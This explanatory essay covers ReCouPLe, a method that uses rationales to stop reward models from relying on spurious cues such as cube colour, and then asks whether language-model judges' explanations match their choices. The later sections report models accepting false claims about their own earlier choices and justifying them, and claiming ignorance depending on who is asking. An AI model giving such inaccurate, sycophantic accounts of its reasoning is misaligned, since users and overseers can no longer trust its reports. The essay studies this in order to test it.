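ReCouPLe, the method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, uses rationales during training to show the learner what matters. It was built for simulated robots. Suppose a person always prefers to see a robot pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger one is always red. The choices alone fit "prefers larger" and "prefers red" equally well, so the person adds "because the cube is larger".

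A fixed language model turns the description of the task into a list of numbers θ and the rationale into another list ψ. A trainable network turns each recorded behaviour into a list φ of the same length. The behaviour's score is

r = φ · θ

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the rationale and a remainder:

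φ_reason = ((φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)) ψ and φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Each part has its own score, r_reason = φ_reason · θ and r_rest = φ_rest · θ, and the two add up to r. Training then does three things:

- It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to r_reason alone, so the stated reason has to account for the choice.
- It penalises the squared difference between the two behaviours' values of r_rest, so the remainder can't account for the choice.
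- It limits the share of the total score that comes from r_reason, so the remainder doesn't shrink to nothing.

In an invented example with two numbers per list, let ψ be (1, 0) and θ be (0.8, 0.6). The preferred behaviour has φ = (2, 3) and the other has φ = (1, 1). Their total scores are 3.4 and 1.4, a gap of 2.0, so an ordinary reward model would already predict the choice with 88% probability and learn little more from this pair. But only 0.8 of the gap lies along the rationale, and the other 1.2 comes from the remainder. ReCouPLe's first term uses only the 0.8, which gives a probability of 69%, so it pushes the behaviours further apart along the rationale. The second term adds a penalty of 1.2² = 1.44, which pushes the remainders together.

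A looser version replaces the second term with one that requires only that the rationale's part of the gap be larger than the remainder's. It also adds the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the total score. This version suits data in which the compared behaviours differ in several ways that matter.

For the main test, the researchers built four tasks in which a robot arm picks, pushes, places or pulls the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was red in the picking and pulling tasks and blue in the other two. Each reward model received either exact data about the cubes or camera images. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each model still preferred the behaviour with the larger cube. The table gives the accuracy after the swap for two of the tasks.

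| Training | Picking, exact data | Pulling, exact data | Picking, images | Pulling, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54.0% | 86.7% | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 70.7% | 90.7% | 53.3% | 58.7% |
| Four tasks, reasons as an extra score to predict | 70.0% | 91.3% | 80.7% | 83.3% |
| Four tasks, ReCouPLe | 77.3% | 86.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Four tasks, looser ReCouPLe | 60.0% | 86.7% | 96.0% | 98.7% |

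An accuracy of 5.3% means the model followed colour almost every time. ReCouPLe nearly eliminated this reliance on colour with images. With exact data its advantage was smaller, and on the pulling task it did slightly worse than training without reasons. Removing the penalty on the remainder lowered its average accuracy on the four tasks with exact data from 87.8% to 74.5%. Supplying rationales therefore isn't enough without a rule for what else may explain the choice.

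Not every choice needed a reason. In a version with two tasks and exact data, accuracy on picking was 82.0% when every pair had a reason and 78.3% when a quarter did. Using sixteen different phrasings of the reason raised accuracy to 86.7%. With 2,000 pairs per task instead of 1,000, ReCouPLe's accuracy rose to 91.3%, while the model without reasons reached only 69.3%.

The researchers also used more varied reasons, such as "lifts puck cleanly", in tasks where an arm moves a puck, sometimes past a wall. They trained on three tasks and tested on a fourth, with only 100 test pairs. ReCouPLe correctly predicted 66.3% of preferences on the new task, compared with 54.7% for the model without reasons. When they tied the background colour to the preferred behaviour and then reversed the link, the looser version scored 79.3% and 90.0% on two tasks, while a model trained on one task without reasons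 scored 23.3% and 11.3%.

The robot's network can't learn from the word "larger" alone which part of its input is size, because it starts with no link between words and cubes. If the larger cube were red in every task, the network could represent redness along the direction of the rationale and satisfy all three terms. Pairing the same rationale with red cubes in some tasks and blue cubes in others rules this out. ReCouPLe's colour tests all combine tasks with opposite correlations, so they don't show how much a rationale helps when a cue misleads in the same direction everywhere. The medical example is such a case, because clinical wording goes with medical training whatever the topic.

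The rationales were also synthetic. In the cube tasks they were always true. In the puck tasks, the researchers picked each reason at random from the parts of the true reward, favoring those that had contributed most to the preference. Human rationales would sometimes be wrong, as when a rater prefers an answer for its confidence but calls it more accurate. Training ReCouPLe on that rationale would tie the preference to accuracy, and the model might learn to treat confidence as accuracy. Testing this would require rationales from real people, along with edited pairs that show what had influenced their preferences.

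### Do models' own explanations match their choices?

Language models that judge answers can explain their choices, but those explanations still need testing. If a judge writes that it prefers answer B for its accuracy, making B inaccurate should reverse the choice, and changing a cue that the explanation leaves out should not. This is the two-sided test, with the reason taken from the model's explanation.

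Some of the evidence on finished assistants already takes this form. In many of the changed answers that Akpinar and colleagues labelled, a model claimed not to know something it had answered when the prompt didn't describe the asker. Ignorance can't fully explain these replies, because removing an irrelevant description brought the answer back. The model may have guessed correctly in some cases, so it would take repeated runs to tell how many of the claims of ignorance were false.

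Wu ran a narrower test of whether models would justify a choice they hadn't made. Fifteen language models chose between two answers and gave their reasons. Wu then calmly told them that they had chosen the other answer and asked them to elaborate. Nine of the models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 accepted only one of 100 such false statements. It had dismissed an answer as unhelpful and repetitive, but praised the same answer as direct and focused after being told that it had preferred it.

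The models could catch a false statement about their choice by rereading their first message. When that message gave the choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. Three other models also accepted significantly more, while six still caught nearly all of them. Models were more likely to accept a false statement when their first preference had been weak. A model that catches every swap has shown only that it can look up what it chose. Its original explanation could still omit the cue that determined the choice, such as the order of the answers.

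Moral judgements raise the same question, since a model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. A model that condemns the baker in Huang and Cai's story about the peanut cookies and the allergic friend may be responding to the danger, or only to the word "peanuts" in a story about a friend. A tester could change the cookies to brownies, which should not change the verdict, and then remove the allergy, which should reverse it. A third version could keep the allergy but make the baker unaware of it, which most people would probably judge less harshly.

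People's answers to these versions are a better guide than their stated principles. In earlier choice-blindness studies that Wu reviews, researchers secretly reversed people's stated moral and political views. People noticed only 33–50% of the reversals, and defended positions opposite to the ones they had taken. Changing one detail at a time can't show how a model weighs one reason against another, so the tester also needs stories in which reasons conflict, such as one where the baker knew about the allergy but the friend had asked for peanuts anyway.
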